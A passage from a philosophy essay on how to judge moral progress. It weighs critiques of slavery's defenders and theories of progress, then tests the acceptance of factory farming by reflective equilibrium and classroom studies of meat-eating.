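Some of the defenders' errors were factual. Robert Norris, a Liverpool slave trader, testified that captives danced during the voyage. William Wilberforce told the Commons in 1789 that crews forced them to dance in chains by threatening to whip them. Norris can be judged here by accuracy, a standard he accepted when he offered the dancing as evidence that the captives were well. The claim that enslaved people were content could be checked in a similar way. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), the philosopher points out that a steady stream of enslaved Americans escaped to the north, while no stream of free workers went south and asked to be slaves.

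Critics also accused slavery's defenders of applying their principles to some people and not to others. The British sang that Britons never would be slaves, and most slaveholders professed the Golden Rule that Equiano quoted. This criticism judges the defenders by consistency, a standard they also accepted. But they could be consistent without giving up slavery, just as the household could value birds consistently at either of two rates. A slaveholder could say that liberty belongs to Englishmen, or that the Golden Rule requires only that he treat a slave kindly, as he would want to be treated if he were one.

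Opponents of slavery could also apply their principles inconsistently. The French philosopher Condorcet held that women should have equal rights at once, because denying them violated their rights. He agreed that slavery violated the rights of the enslaved, yet proposed to free them so slowly that many would have stayed slaves for decades. Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias. But Condorcet could also have become consistent by making women wait, so consistency alone can't explain why immediate emancipation would have been the better correction.

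Another criticism is that slaveholders reasoned in their own interest. English courts already held that nobody should be judge in his own case, so the standard was familiar. Slaveholders' self-interest is a reason to distrust their conclusions about slavery, but it does not prove those conclusions false, because people can also profit from true beliefs.

Slaveholders also refused to listen to the people they enslaved. Courts in Britain's Caribbean colonies generally would not hear evidence from enslaved people against whites, but they accepted it against other enslaved people, so the judges cannot have thought enslaved people incapable of testifying. When no white defendant was threatened, colonial judges weighed testimony by whether the witness was in a position to know. Anyone who used that standard in every case would also have heard enslaved people's evidence against whites.

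The hardest charge to press is that defenders simply cared too little about the people they enslaved. Suppose that enslaving someone brings the owner a benefit of 10 and costs the enslaved person 100. Two owners might support slavery for different reasons:

| | Loss he thinks the enslaved person suffers | Weight he gives that loss | Loss as he counts it | Loss as he counts it once he knows the truth |
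|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed owner | 5 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Callous owner | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |

Both owners count the loss as 5, which is less than 10, so they behave in the same way. Once the misinformed owner learns the truth, his own standard requires him to oppose slavery. The callous owner already knows the truth. To call his weight of 0.05 too low, a critic needs a standard for weights, such as the principle that one person's suffering matters as much as another's, and the callous owner does not accept that principle.

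The historical record suggests that many defenders of slavery were at least partly like the misinformed owner. Anderson says that many slaveholders believed they were doing right and wrote many volumes claiming that their slaves were happy. If they hadn't cared at all about their slaves' suffering, they would have had little reason to deny it, except to persuade readers who did care. But self-interest can also keep a person misinformed, and a slaveholder who avoids finding out what his slaves suffer may not differ much from one who knows and doesn't mind.

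### The symmetry problem

Almost everyone alive today ranks present values on slavery above those of 1750, but people in 1750 would have ranked their own values above ours on many subjects. As with V and V′, each age's values rank highest by its own standard. Because of this symmetry problem, the approval of later people proves little.

The problem remains even if history seems to show steady improvement. Imagine that a society's values are a point on a line, and that in each generation a coin toss moves the point one step left or right. These values are not heading anywhere. Now let the people alive after 100 tosses measure how far each earlier generation was from their own position. For a generation *n* tosses ago, the typical distance is √*n* steps:

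| Generations ago | 100 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from present values | 10 steps | 5 steps | 2 steps | 0 steps |

People whose values had changed by chance would look back and see a long approach towards the values they now hold, and would probably call it progress. They would have seen the same pattern if chance had led them to different values.

One response starts from cases that nobody seriously doubts. The philosopher Dale Jamieson proposes that any measure of moral progress must count the abolition of slavery, the reduction of poverty, the extension of liberty and a few other changes as improvements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, he concedes that his list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. A society that prized hierarchy and war would list different changes, so the proposal does not remove the symmetry.

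A better response is that the phrase "the values of 1750" is misleading. Hundreds of thousands of people in Britain's colonies were enslaved in 1750, and the evidence is that they hated it. Condemning slavery therefore sides with some people of that age against others, rather than imposing a later opinion on all of them. This response has a limit, because someone can hate being a slave without thinking that nobody should be one. Slaves attacked slavery from time to time in many civilisations, but the historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that no lasting moral campaign against the institution existed before the British one. Cugoano did condemn slavery for everyone, and he wrote when that campaign had barely begun.

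To get further, a defender of progress needs a test that does not simply ask whether the new values resemble our own.

### Would they have agreed if they had known the facts?

One of Nesov's commenters gave the example of lending at interest, which shows this test at its best. The medieval Church condemned it, but hardly anyone in Britain now objects to an ordinary mortgage.

Suppose a farmer whose crop has failed borrows ten bushels of grain to feed his family, and has to repay twelve from another poor harvest. The lender profits from his hunger. Now suppose a merchant borrows £100 at 10% and turns it into £130 by trade. He repays £110, which leaves him £20 better off and the lender £10 better off. Someone who condemned interest because it exploits the desperate has no reason to condemn the second loan. Perhaps he had mostly seen loans of the first kind. Learning about the second kind would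 change his view of interest but not his concern for the poor.

Other critics of charging interest had different reasons. Thomas Aquinas argued that money is used up when someone spends it, so a lender who asks for the money back and also charges for its use is selling something that doesn't exist. The merchant's profit doesn't rebut that argument, and learning of it wouldn't change the mind of someone who condemned interest because he believed God forbade it. So the test can give different results for different medieval critics, depending on what each cared about.

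Slavery is a harder case for the test of whether people would keep their values if they knew the facts. John Newton captained slave ships before he became a clergyman, and he knew the facts of the voyage better than almost anyone in Parliament. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes him as deeply religious and without scruples about the trade at the time. He looked back on it with horror only later, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. A defender of the test could plausibly say that Newton still had something to learn, such as how the voyage felt to the people below deck. But if "the facts" include whatever it takes to make a slave trader sorry, the test can hardly fail, and it no longer distinguishes learning from persuasion.

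### Using old concepts better

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams describes a kind of moral progress that requires no new facts. On her view, moral beliefs improve when people understand more deeply the moral concepts they already have, and practices improve when people build that understanding into their conduct and institutions. Cugoano's argument is a good example. His readers all had the concept of robbery and agreed that it included taking a man's property by force. He asked them to see that it also includes taking a man's labour by force.

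Calling Cugoano's argument "deeper" is difficult to justify, because slaveholders also argued from existing concepts. They said that respect for property, rightly understood, forbade Parliament from taking away slaves they had lawfully bought. Both sides extended a familiar idea to a disputed case, and a critic can say that we call Cugoano's extension deeper because we agree with it.

Moody-Adams can reply that some extensions fit a concept's purpose better than others. Robbery is wrong largely because of what it does to the victim, and forced labour does the same to its victims on a greater scale. The slaveholders' appeal to property had to assume that a person can be property, which was the point in dispute. The reply works well within a tradition whose members agree on what the concept is for, and Moody-Adams limits her claims to such local progress. Her criticism would not reach a society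 that had no concept for Cugoano to extend. The reply also doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of people, and *Educação e progresso moral* (2023) sets out a non-realist version of her criterion that treats this as an advantage for moral education.

### Did the change remove a source of bias?

Anderson thinks that philosophers rely too much on careful thought. People with power over others can impose rules that suit them, and their victims' silence lets them believe that everyone accepts those rules. More thinking by the same people will not correct this, as Condorcet's timetable shows. She thinks the remedy is contention, her term for the petitions, strikes, boycotts, escapes and revolts through which people show that they reject a rule and make it hard for others to carry on as usual.

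She compares this to the double-blind drug trial, which keeps researchers' hopes from affecting their results. Such a trial does not guarantee a true answer, but its answer deserves more confidence than one reached without it. In the same way, a moral conclusion that people reach after hearing from those at the bottom of society deserves more confidence than one that slaveholders reach among themselves. This partly breaks the symmetry, because people in 1750 already knew that self-interest distorts judgement, and nobody has to condemn slavery first to see that slaveholders had an interest in it.

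*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) also uses what happened after emancipation as evidence. It treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a set of experiments in how people would work once they were free. Freed people disputed the terms of that work, and in each place they ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. Many of them had also lived under both slavery and free labor, which no philosopher theorizing about slavery from a distance had done.

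The most serious objection is that anyone can engage in contention. Caribbean planters and their allies organised too, and some slaveholders in the United States went to war rather than accept abolition. If resistance shows that a rule is unacceptable to those who resist, then abolition was unacceptable as well. Anderson would answer that the slaveholders already had a hearing. Contention corrects the bias that comes from power without accountability, and the planters were the ones who had that bias. This answer seems right, but it doesn't cover everyone. Infants cannot organise a boycott, so a bias against them would need some other remedy. Removing a bias also doesn't settle how much weight each person should have, so an impartial judge who has heard everybody still needs a reason to count them equally.

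### Did the change solve a problem people recognised?

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher in the pragmatist tradition, sees morality as a kind of social technology. He thinks it began as a way for small groups to deal with "altruism failures", in which members ignored one another's wishes and so damaged the group. In his view, morality progresses by solving such problems, as medicine progresses by treating diseases, and has no final goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Kitcher calls this "progress from" as opposed to "progress to".

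In the case of slavery, people easily recognised that there was a problem, but they disagreed about what it was. Enslaved Jamaicans thought it was slavery, while the planters thought it was rebellion and that more soldiers would solve it. Kitcher therefore asks what solution everyone affected would endorse in an ideal conversation, where all of them are present, fully informed and sympathetic to one another.

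The participants in that conversation would reject slavery, but a planter could refuse to join them. The rules require that everyone affected have a voice and that each participant care about the rest, and the planter denied most of this. Kitcher can reply that the rules follow from the purpose of morality, since nobody can repair a failure of altruism while ignoring the people it harms. Yet on his own account, morality first served the members of a small group. A planter could say that it still does, and that the enslaved are not members. Kitcher would need a reason beyond morality's original function to include them in the conversation.

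Rahel Jaeggi, a critical theorist, relies even less on a goal. *Trust the Process* (Sauer, 2025) examines her proposal that theorists should stop picking out particular changes as improvements, a habit she associates with colonial thinking. She wants them to understand progress as a process in which people learn from experience and so block certain forms of regression. This avoids judging the past by a list of modern opinions, but theorists still have to distinguish learning from other kinds of change. For example, the Britons who lost interest in abolition during the reaction to the French Revolution had also drawn a lesson from experience.

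### Lists of improvements

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell doubt that moral progress is a single thing. They list nine types, and call the list incomplete. The types include better compliance with valid moral norms, better moral reasoning, and a better understanding of who has moral standing. Another is "proper demoralisation", in which people rightly stop treating something as a moral matter. Abolition would be progress of several types, and the acceptance of ordinary interest on loans looks like demoralisation.

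Words such as "valid", "better" and "proper" do not solve the symmetry problem. A bishop in 1300 could have accepted every item on the list and still counted the spread of lending as moral decline. Buchanan and Powell reply that their account is provisional. People today have biases of their own, so some entries may turn out not to be progress at all, and people improve their norms by using their capacity to question them. This reply is candid, but a provisional standard still depends on the values of the people who hold it. Better reasoning is the most useful item on the list, because a bishop and a banker could agree that an argument contains a contradiction even if they disagreed about whether charging interest is wrong.

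A simpler theory, associated with Peter Singer, is that moral progress consists mainly in extending moral concern to more beings. Rafael Ruiz argues, in a paper summarised in LSE's *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), that this captures part of moral progress but is too coarse to be the leading theory of it. Abolition supports his view. Condorcet already extended moral concern to enslaved people and acknowledged their rights, but he still wronged them by proposing to leave them in slavery for decades. *Moral Progress*, a 2025 article, distinguishes improvement in moral theory, in conduct and in the world as measured by social well-being, and offers definitions of each that are meant to avoid circularity. Even a non-circular definition would not persuade the callous owner if he does not care about social well-being.

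### Whether agreement points to moral truth

Michael Huemer, a moral realist, thinks history provides the independent standard. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he lists changes in attitude that all seem to run in one direction. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. By modern standards the world had no democracies in 1800, and now about half its countries are democratic. Huemer says these changes fit a single outlook, have continued for centuries and have reached nearly every society, which random changes would not do.

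His explanation is that people have some ability to see moral truths, and that liberal values, meaning equality, individual dignity and opposition to needless violence, are roughly true. The ability is weak, and culture and self-interest often overpower it. But in any generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest. They persuade others, and the next generation starts from their improved views. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended tolerance to atheists too. Since people tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust, the injustice of slavery made its abolition likely.

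The same account answers the challenge that most of us would have accepted slavery if we had been born among slaveholders. Huemer compares our rejection of slavery to the belief that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Most people believe this because their society's experts do, and in an earlier century they would have trusted experts who were wrong. They still know the Earth's age, because their society reached that belief through a reliable process. If the process that led society to reject slavery was also reliable, then people raised to reject it can know that slavery is wrong.

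A sceptic doubts that it was reliable. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the history fits anti-realism better than realism, and that anti-realists have more ways to explain it than Huemer allows. Huemer doubts that slavery, torture and the exclusion of women each declined for a separate reason, but the declines could share a cause unrelated to moral insight. As trade and literacy gave power to people who had none, each group could demand respect for itself, and the results would look like a coherent outlook. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, holds that cultural evolution, not realism, explains the origins of welcome moral change.

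The number of countries is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 49 countries banned slavery after deliberating separately, their bans would represent about 49 independent judgments, but if they all followed one powerful neighbour, the bans would represent closer to one. Britain's navy suppressed the slave trade for decades, and Britain cajoled or coerced other European empires into giving it up. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British campaign to a particular group of people and to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. He thinks abolition was far from inevitable. His view is supported by the fact that a lasting movement arose only once, since an inevitable change should have had several independent beginnings.

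Huemer has a fair reply. Modern science also spread from a few places, and nobody concludes that its estimate of the Earth's age is just a European custom. The important question is whether people who encounter an idea accept it for good reasons. In science they can check, because a geologist in Egypt can date the same rocks and get the same figure. For slavery, the closest equivalent is the testimony of people who lived under it, which was much the same in Jamaica, Haiti and the United States. That testimony establishes what slavery did to them, but not that the callous owner should have cared. Huemer attributes that judgment to a separate capacity for moral insight. His historical evidence for this capacity would be much stronger if societies out of contact with Britain had reached the same conclusion on their own.

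## Industrial animal farming: testing a present value by reflective equilibrium

Slavery is an easy case in one respect, because almost everyone today disagrees with its defenders. It is harder to test a value that most people still hold, since most of those judging it also live by it. One example is the acceptance of factory farming, which keeps large numbers of animals in close confinement to produce cheap meat. Most people who eat this meat see nothing gravely wrong in doing so, but many philosophers criticize that view. According to figures in Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year if Americans ate 3% less meat. That implies a current total of about 8.5 billion animals a year. Roughly 98% of them are in factory farms.

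### The argument that we are probably wrong about something

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale, and the responsibility of many members of society. His inductive argument has four steps:

1. Nearly every past society committed such wrongs, for example by oppressing people for their race, sex or religion, or by routinely torturing prisoners.
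2. Many of the people responsible sincerely believed that they were acting well.
3. We are in much the same position as they were, since we know how far our values have improved but not how far they still have to go.
4. So we are probably committing such wrongs too.

The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams admits that some generation could be the first to get everything right, but he thinks that generation's parents would most likely have got nearly everything right. His own parents, however, grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

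Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. If we are 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not a catastrophe, and the 15 are independent, the chance that none of them is a catastrophe is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. It is therefore more likely than not that at least one is. Williams thinks the real chance of error is higher, because a full list would be much longer.

But moral errors may not be independent. A society that is wrong about which beings matter could be wrong about several practices for that one reason. If the 15 practices fall into five groups of three, and the practices in each group are either all catastrophic or all not, the chance of at least one catastrophe drops from 54% to 23%, which is still high enough to take seriously.

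### Which standard counts the past errors

The induction starts from a count of past errors, and the count depends on the standard used.

| Standard | Verdict on past societies | Verdict on ours |
|---|---|---|
| The values most people hold now | Mostly wrong | Right, almost by definition |
| The values people will hold in 2200 | Unknown | Wrong wherever values have changed, for whatever reason |
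| Moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes | Mostly wrong, if we judge them correctly | Unknown |
| Each society's own principles, applied consistently and with accurate facts | Often wrong | Open to testing now |

The past looks bad by present values, but we learn nothing about ourselves from that. We will very likely turn out to be wrong about something by future values, but that would be true even if values changed at random. A commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a LessWrong post about Williams's article, thinks we have no better standard than these. The commenter says that people in a hundred years may see catastrophes in the society of 2025, but that no single frame of reference is the true one.

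Williams writes for fellow moral realists, so he has the third standard in mind. A realist must then trust present values enough to judge the past by them while suspecting that some of them are wrong. He can consistently do both, just as a doctor can be sure that bloodletting harmed patients and still expect some current treatments to be harmful. But the more errors a realist suspects in present values, the less he can rely on them to count past errors.

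The fourth standard assumes less. Slavery's defenders often failed by standards they accepted themselves. If other past societies did too, then ours probably does as well, and someone who rejects moral realism can accept that conclusion. But it doesn't tell us which of our practices is at fault. The LessWrong writer reasons in the opposite direction. He believes a catastrophe is possible mainly because he thinks factory farming already is one. To check his claim about factory farming against our own principles, we need a way to work out what those principles imply.

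### How reflective equilibrium works

Reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment that offered one way to stop the regress of justification, is also a way to work out what our principles imply. The idea comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in the 1950s asked how anyone could justify a rule of reasoning. He answered that we test the rules and the inferences we accept against each other. For example, if we accepted the rule that if all dogs are mammals, any mammal is a dog, we would have to conclude that a cat is a dog, so we drop the rule. A gambler who expects tails after five heads should instead drop the inference, because it conflicts with rules of probability that he has better reason to keep.

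John Rawls named reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are calm and reasonably well informed, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. These judgements can be about single cases or general principles.

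Rawls also allowed people to set aside judgements in which they have little confidence. Critics think this could remove the wrong ones. Someone on the far right might be only weakly inclined towards equality, and setting that inclination aside would leave him with the convictions that most need correcting.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, people look for principles that match their initial judgements and change those judgements only slightly, so they end up with a more orderly statement of what they already thought. Rawls preferred *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from philosophy and science. Any judgement may change, including the ones they were surest of at the start. Nobody could consider every principle and argument, so real attempts only approach this ideal.

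Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium, described it as a fit among considered judgements, moral principles, and background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what morality is for. He added that the background theories must support the principles for reasons that don't just repeat the judgements, since otherwise they add no further support. He compared this to how scientists distinguish laws from accidents. A wider theory explains why copper conducts electricity, but none supports "every coin in my pocket is silver", even if that fits everything I have observed.

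### Whether coherence is evidence of anything

Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think people's confidence in their moral beliefs matches how credible those beliefs are. If it doesn't, reflective equilibrium may produce only a coherent fiction.

Suppose, as an analogy, that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three witnesses independently say it is true.

| Chance that each witness is right | Chance that the claim is true, given that all three agree |
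|---|---|
| 60% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% |

Agreement makes the claim more likely only if the witnesses are right more often than chance, and it counts for less if they have copied one another. If the third witness in the top row only repeats the second, the figure falls from 77% to 69%. Daniels's requirement of independent support guards against such copying, but it can't make an unreliable judgement reliable.

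Some philosophers therefore interpret reflective equilibrium as a modest form of foundationalism, in which a considered judgement has some credibility before anyone checks whether it fits with others. Most interpret it as a form of coherentism, in which beliefs get their justification from the system they belong to. Coherentists can reply to Brandt that the system includes beliefs about when people judge reliably, which give grounds for rejecting judgements made in anger or from self-interest. But those beliefs also need support, and nobody has a separate record of right moral answers to check them against.

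The other common complaint is that careful people can reach different equilibria, and one person may be able to reach several. T. M. Scanlon advises people who disagree to retrace their reasoning, find where it diverged, and ask who made the better decision there. If they find no mistake on either side, he would say that both views are justified. Rawls was willing to call the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. Realists such as David Brink think it can still provide evidence of such truths.

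### Running the procedure on farmed meat

Suppose Anna buys ordinary supermarket meat and wants to know whether she should. She begins with four judgements:

- It is wrong to make dogs fight for entertainment.
- It is acceptable to buy ordinary supermarket meat.
- It would be wrong to farm human beings, including those with no greater mental abilities than a pig.
- If a fire traps a child and a pig and she can save only one, she should save the child.

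She also accepts the principle that nobody should cause severe suffering without a serious reason. She finds good evidence that pigs, cows and chickens can suffer, and that factory farms make them suffer a great deal. She could eat well without meat, though she would miss the taste and convenience.

Her principle and these facts conflict with her judgement about supermarket meat. The philosopher James Rachels called this reasoning the basic argument for vegetarianism. As Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) summarise it in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, modern meat production involves substantial suffering, and enjoying the taste of meat does not justify that suffering.

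Anna can't resolve the conflict by arguing that one shopper makes no difference. Suppose the shop changes its order only in steps of 100 chickens. If she buys one fewer chicken, she has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of reducing the order by 100, so on average she reduces it by one. Her share of the responsibility is about the same as if the farmer raised each chicken to order.

### Two stable endpoints

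Anna could keep her principle and change what she buys. She could still save the child before the pig, perhaps because the child has more to lose. She wouldn't have to condemn all killing of animals, so she might eat meat from animals that had lived well and accept that growing crops kills some field animals. But she would have to conclude that most of her friends and relatives take part in a serious wrong.

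Or she could keep buying meat and narrow the principle so that it forbids causing severe suffering without a serious reason only when the victim is human. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended a contractualist theory that would support her. It holds that moral rules are the ones rational agents could agree on for dealing with one another. Animals can't make agreements, so the rules don't protect them directly.

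Anna would then need new reasons for her other judgements. She could follow Immanuel Kant and condemn dogfighting because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. She could protect every human, whatever their abilities, because a rule that left some out would make everyone less secure.

| | She revises the practice | She revises the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Causing severe suffering | Needs a serious reason, whoever suffers | Needs a serious reason if the victim is human |
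| Supermarket meat | Wrong, if it comes from a factory farm | Acceptable |
| Dogfighting | Wrong because of what it does to the dogs | Wrong because of what it does to people |
| Farming humans | Wrong because of what it does to them | Wrong because the agreed rules protect all humans |
| The fire | Save the child | Save the child |

Each column is consistent and agrees with the same facts about farms.

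### What would decide between them

Some of the disagreement is factual. The second column relies on the claim that dogfighting makes people crueller to one another and that factory farming does so less or not at all. Researchers could study whether slaughterhouse work has that effect. If it does, Kant's reason for condemning dogfighting would count against cheap meat too.

Under Daniels's requirement, Anna should also ask whether she would find contractualism convincing if she had never wanted to eat meat. If she accepts it only because it lets her keep her habits, it gives her narrower principle no independent support. The same goes for the view that suffering matters equally whoever feels it, if she adopted it only because pictures of a farm upset her.

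New cases can test both endpoints. Alastair Norcross imagines a man who has lost the ability to taste chocolate and can enjoy it again only with a hormone that puppies produce when tortured. He tortures puppies to get it, but takes no pleasure in their pain. Most people think he acts terribly. Someone in the second column can say this is wrong because it will make him dangerous to people, but would then have to accept that he does nothing wrong if it doesn't. Many people would find that harder to accept than giving up supermarket meat.

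Giving animals low moral weight is also not enough to defend factory farming. Williams supposes that pigs are one hundredth as conscious as humans, and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year, and on these assumptions that would be as bad as killing a million people. The second column therefore holds only if the weight of an animal's suffering is close to zero.

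Finally, Anna's judgement about supermarket meat barely qualifies as a considered judgement in Rawls's sense, because she benefits from it whenever she eats that meat. This is a good reason to give the judgement less weight, but it doesn't show that it is false. A committed vegetarian also has something at stake, since it would be unpleasant to learn that years of sacrifice were pointless.

For most people who start where Anna does, these considerations favour changing the practice, but they do not force everyone to that conclusion. A convinced contractualist can accept the puppy case, know what happens on farms, and still support the practice without contradicting himself. Like the callous slaveholder, he gives the victims' suffering very little weight, and consistency does not require him to give it more.

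### What students did after a class on meat

In 2017, Schwitzgebel and colleagues measured the effect of a little reflection on this subject in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the students read Rachels's article, discussed it for 50 minutes in small groups, and received a link to an optional film that included factory farm footage. The rest read and discussed an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity. The researchers then compared what the two groups bought on campus, using 13,642 purchases by the 495 students with usable meal card records.

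Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after studying meat ethics. But Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say eating meat was wrong, yet reported eating about as much of it.

Schwitzgebel was mistaken. In 2019 the same researchers ran a follow-up, in which every student in three courses studied meat ethics and about half of the discussion groups watched the film in class. The table shows the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat:

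| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, students outside the courses | 52% | 53% |

Opinions changed too. In 2017, 43% of the meat ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. In 2019, agreement rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it, and the film had no detectable effect on the increase.

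These findings warrant caution. The 2017 researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and the same share of each group, 10%, bought a meal without meat, though only a third of the students used their vouchers. The follow-up had usable purchase records for only 113 of the students who took the class. Without the film, the fall in larger purchases was too small to distinguish from chance, although the fall across all purchases, from 30% to 25%, was just large enough. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out some unknown difference between the 2017 groups, and that another nudge might reverse the effect.

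Changes in opinion also predicted behaviour poorly. In 2017, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. In the follow-up, students who called factory-farmed meat unethical still chose meat in 35% of their larger purchases. The researchers found hardly any students who became vegetarian. Many students seem to have reached neither of Anna's endpoints and instead kept buying food they said was wrong, though somewhat less often.

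It is unclear how much of the change came from argument. Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors gave reason a larger role. The teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in 2017 were all vegetarians. Most in 2019 were not, and their students cut back by about as much, which is evidence that students weren't just copying their teachers. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues also invited the 2019 students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Overall 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. In one room a student stood up and announced they would pledge, and others seemed to follow.

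The classes also didn't test the whole method, because the only assigned article argued against eating meat, though students heard objections in discussion. The researchers chose the topic partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. An experiment that also assigned Carruthers to some students would show whether they moved towards the better argument or towards whichever one they read. The charity lesson suggests that people don't simply follow the reading, since students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were less inclined to give up luxuries than students who had read about meat.

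Other studies have had mixed results. According to the follow-up, after Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the effects of meat on health and the climate, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases, then drifted back over the year. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found that even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate. A meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials concluded that no approach reliably reduces consumption of meat and animal products. In *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, Jan (2025) judged that major flaws undermined that analysis, including guesswork in coding effect sizes.

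### The order in which people meet the cases

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether practised philosophers reflect more steadily than first-year students, using cases that philosophers know well. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that sends it towards one person instead. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. People who read the footbridge case first are more likely to judge the two cases alike and to disapprove of pulling the switch.

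In a 2012 study, the order in which cases were presented affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. It also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as whether it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and consider different versions of the case before answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effects.

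These results are a problem for reflective equilibrium, because the order of the cases influenced both judgements and principles. If Anna meets the puppy case first, she may settle on a broad principle against causing suffering and give up supermarket meat. If she starts with the burning building, she may settle on a principle about the special importance of humans and keep eating it. She would think either conclusion well considered, although the difference came from the order of the cases, which she regards as irrelevant.

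Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium includes psychology among its background theories, so Anna can learn about order effects and correct for them. She could work through the cases in both orders and rely only on judgements that stay the same. This is sensible, but it may leave her with too few judgements to choose between her endpoints. The experiments can show that a judgement is unstable, but not which version is right.

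### Bad starting points and quick intuitions

Reflective equilibrium can also go wrong if people start with terrible judgements. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that someone could be calm, well informed and confident in the judgement that killing at random is a duty, and could then build a coherent system around it. Schwitzgebel's Knobheads, an imaginary people with consistent but monstrous values, are an extreme example of this problem.

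One reply is that the method allows radical change, so a bad judgement has to survive every argument against it. This helps someone like Anna, whose other judgements conflict with buying meat, but not someone whose judgements all agree. Defenders also compare the random killer to a scientist with a fixed commitment to creationism, who can follow scientific procedure and still reach absurd results. But other scientists can show the creationist fossils, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for the killer.

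Critics would prefer to exclude unreasonable judgements from the start. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse, because people would need to choose a moral standard for excluding them before hearing the arguments about that standard. A standard chosen in 1750 might have excluded Cugoano's judgement that the enslaved have a duty to escape.

Singer objects in particular to the use of intuitions. Using brain scans, Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered pushing the man off the footbridge than when they considered flipping the switch. Singer argues that people evolved to recoil from killing at close quarters but not from killing with a switch, because only the first was possible a million years ago. He thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a method of killing has existed, so the difference in people's reactions shouldn't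 count.

For meat, this objection applies to both sides. Students who recoil from film of a slaughterhouse are reacting quickly and emotionally, but so are shoppers who feel at ease with a packet of bacon because nothing about it reminds them of a pig. Folke Tersman, defending reflective equilibrium, says that people could exclude judgements distorted by emotion, or include them and revise them in the light of Singer's theory. Singer finds such replies exasperating and says that a method that can absorb every criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon largely accepts this charge but says that the method does rule out deciding in advance that one class of judgements counts and another doesn't. Singer's argument depends on the judgement that the age of a method of killing is morally irrelevant. That judgement is calmer and more general than the urge not to push the man, which is some reason to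 trust it more, but it could not have come from evolutionary theory or a brain scan.

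## The better-informed self: what you would value if you knew more

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an easy example of someone whose concern is misplaced by his own standard. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot that aliens built, and it feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way.

A test of this kind might help Anna. Reflective equilibrium left her with two stable endpoints, one that allows supermarket meat and one that forbids it, and both fit the facts she had. She could ask what she would value if she knew far more and had fully taken in what she already knows. If she would then refuse the meat, her present acceptance of it is flawed by a standard that is still, in a sense, her own.

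### More than a factual mistake

Alfred is mistaken about means. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, and taking Doggo to the park doesn't achieve that. Telling him the truth doesn't change his terminal value. In most of Carlsmith's other examples, knowing more or reflecting more changes something besides a belief about means.

Betty feels passionately about a cause, but only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. If she knew this, she would reject the feeling. She would have learned where the feeling came from, which doesn't directly show whether the cause is good.

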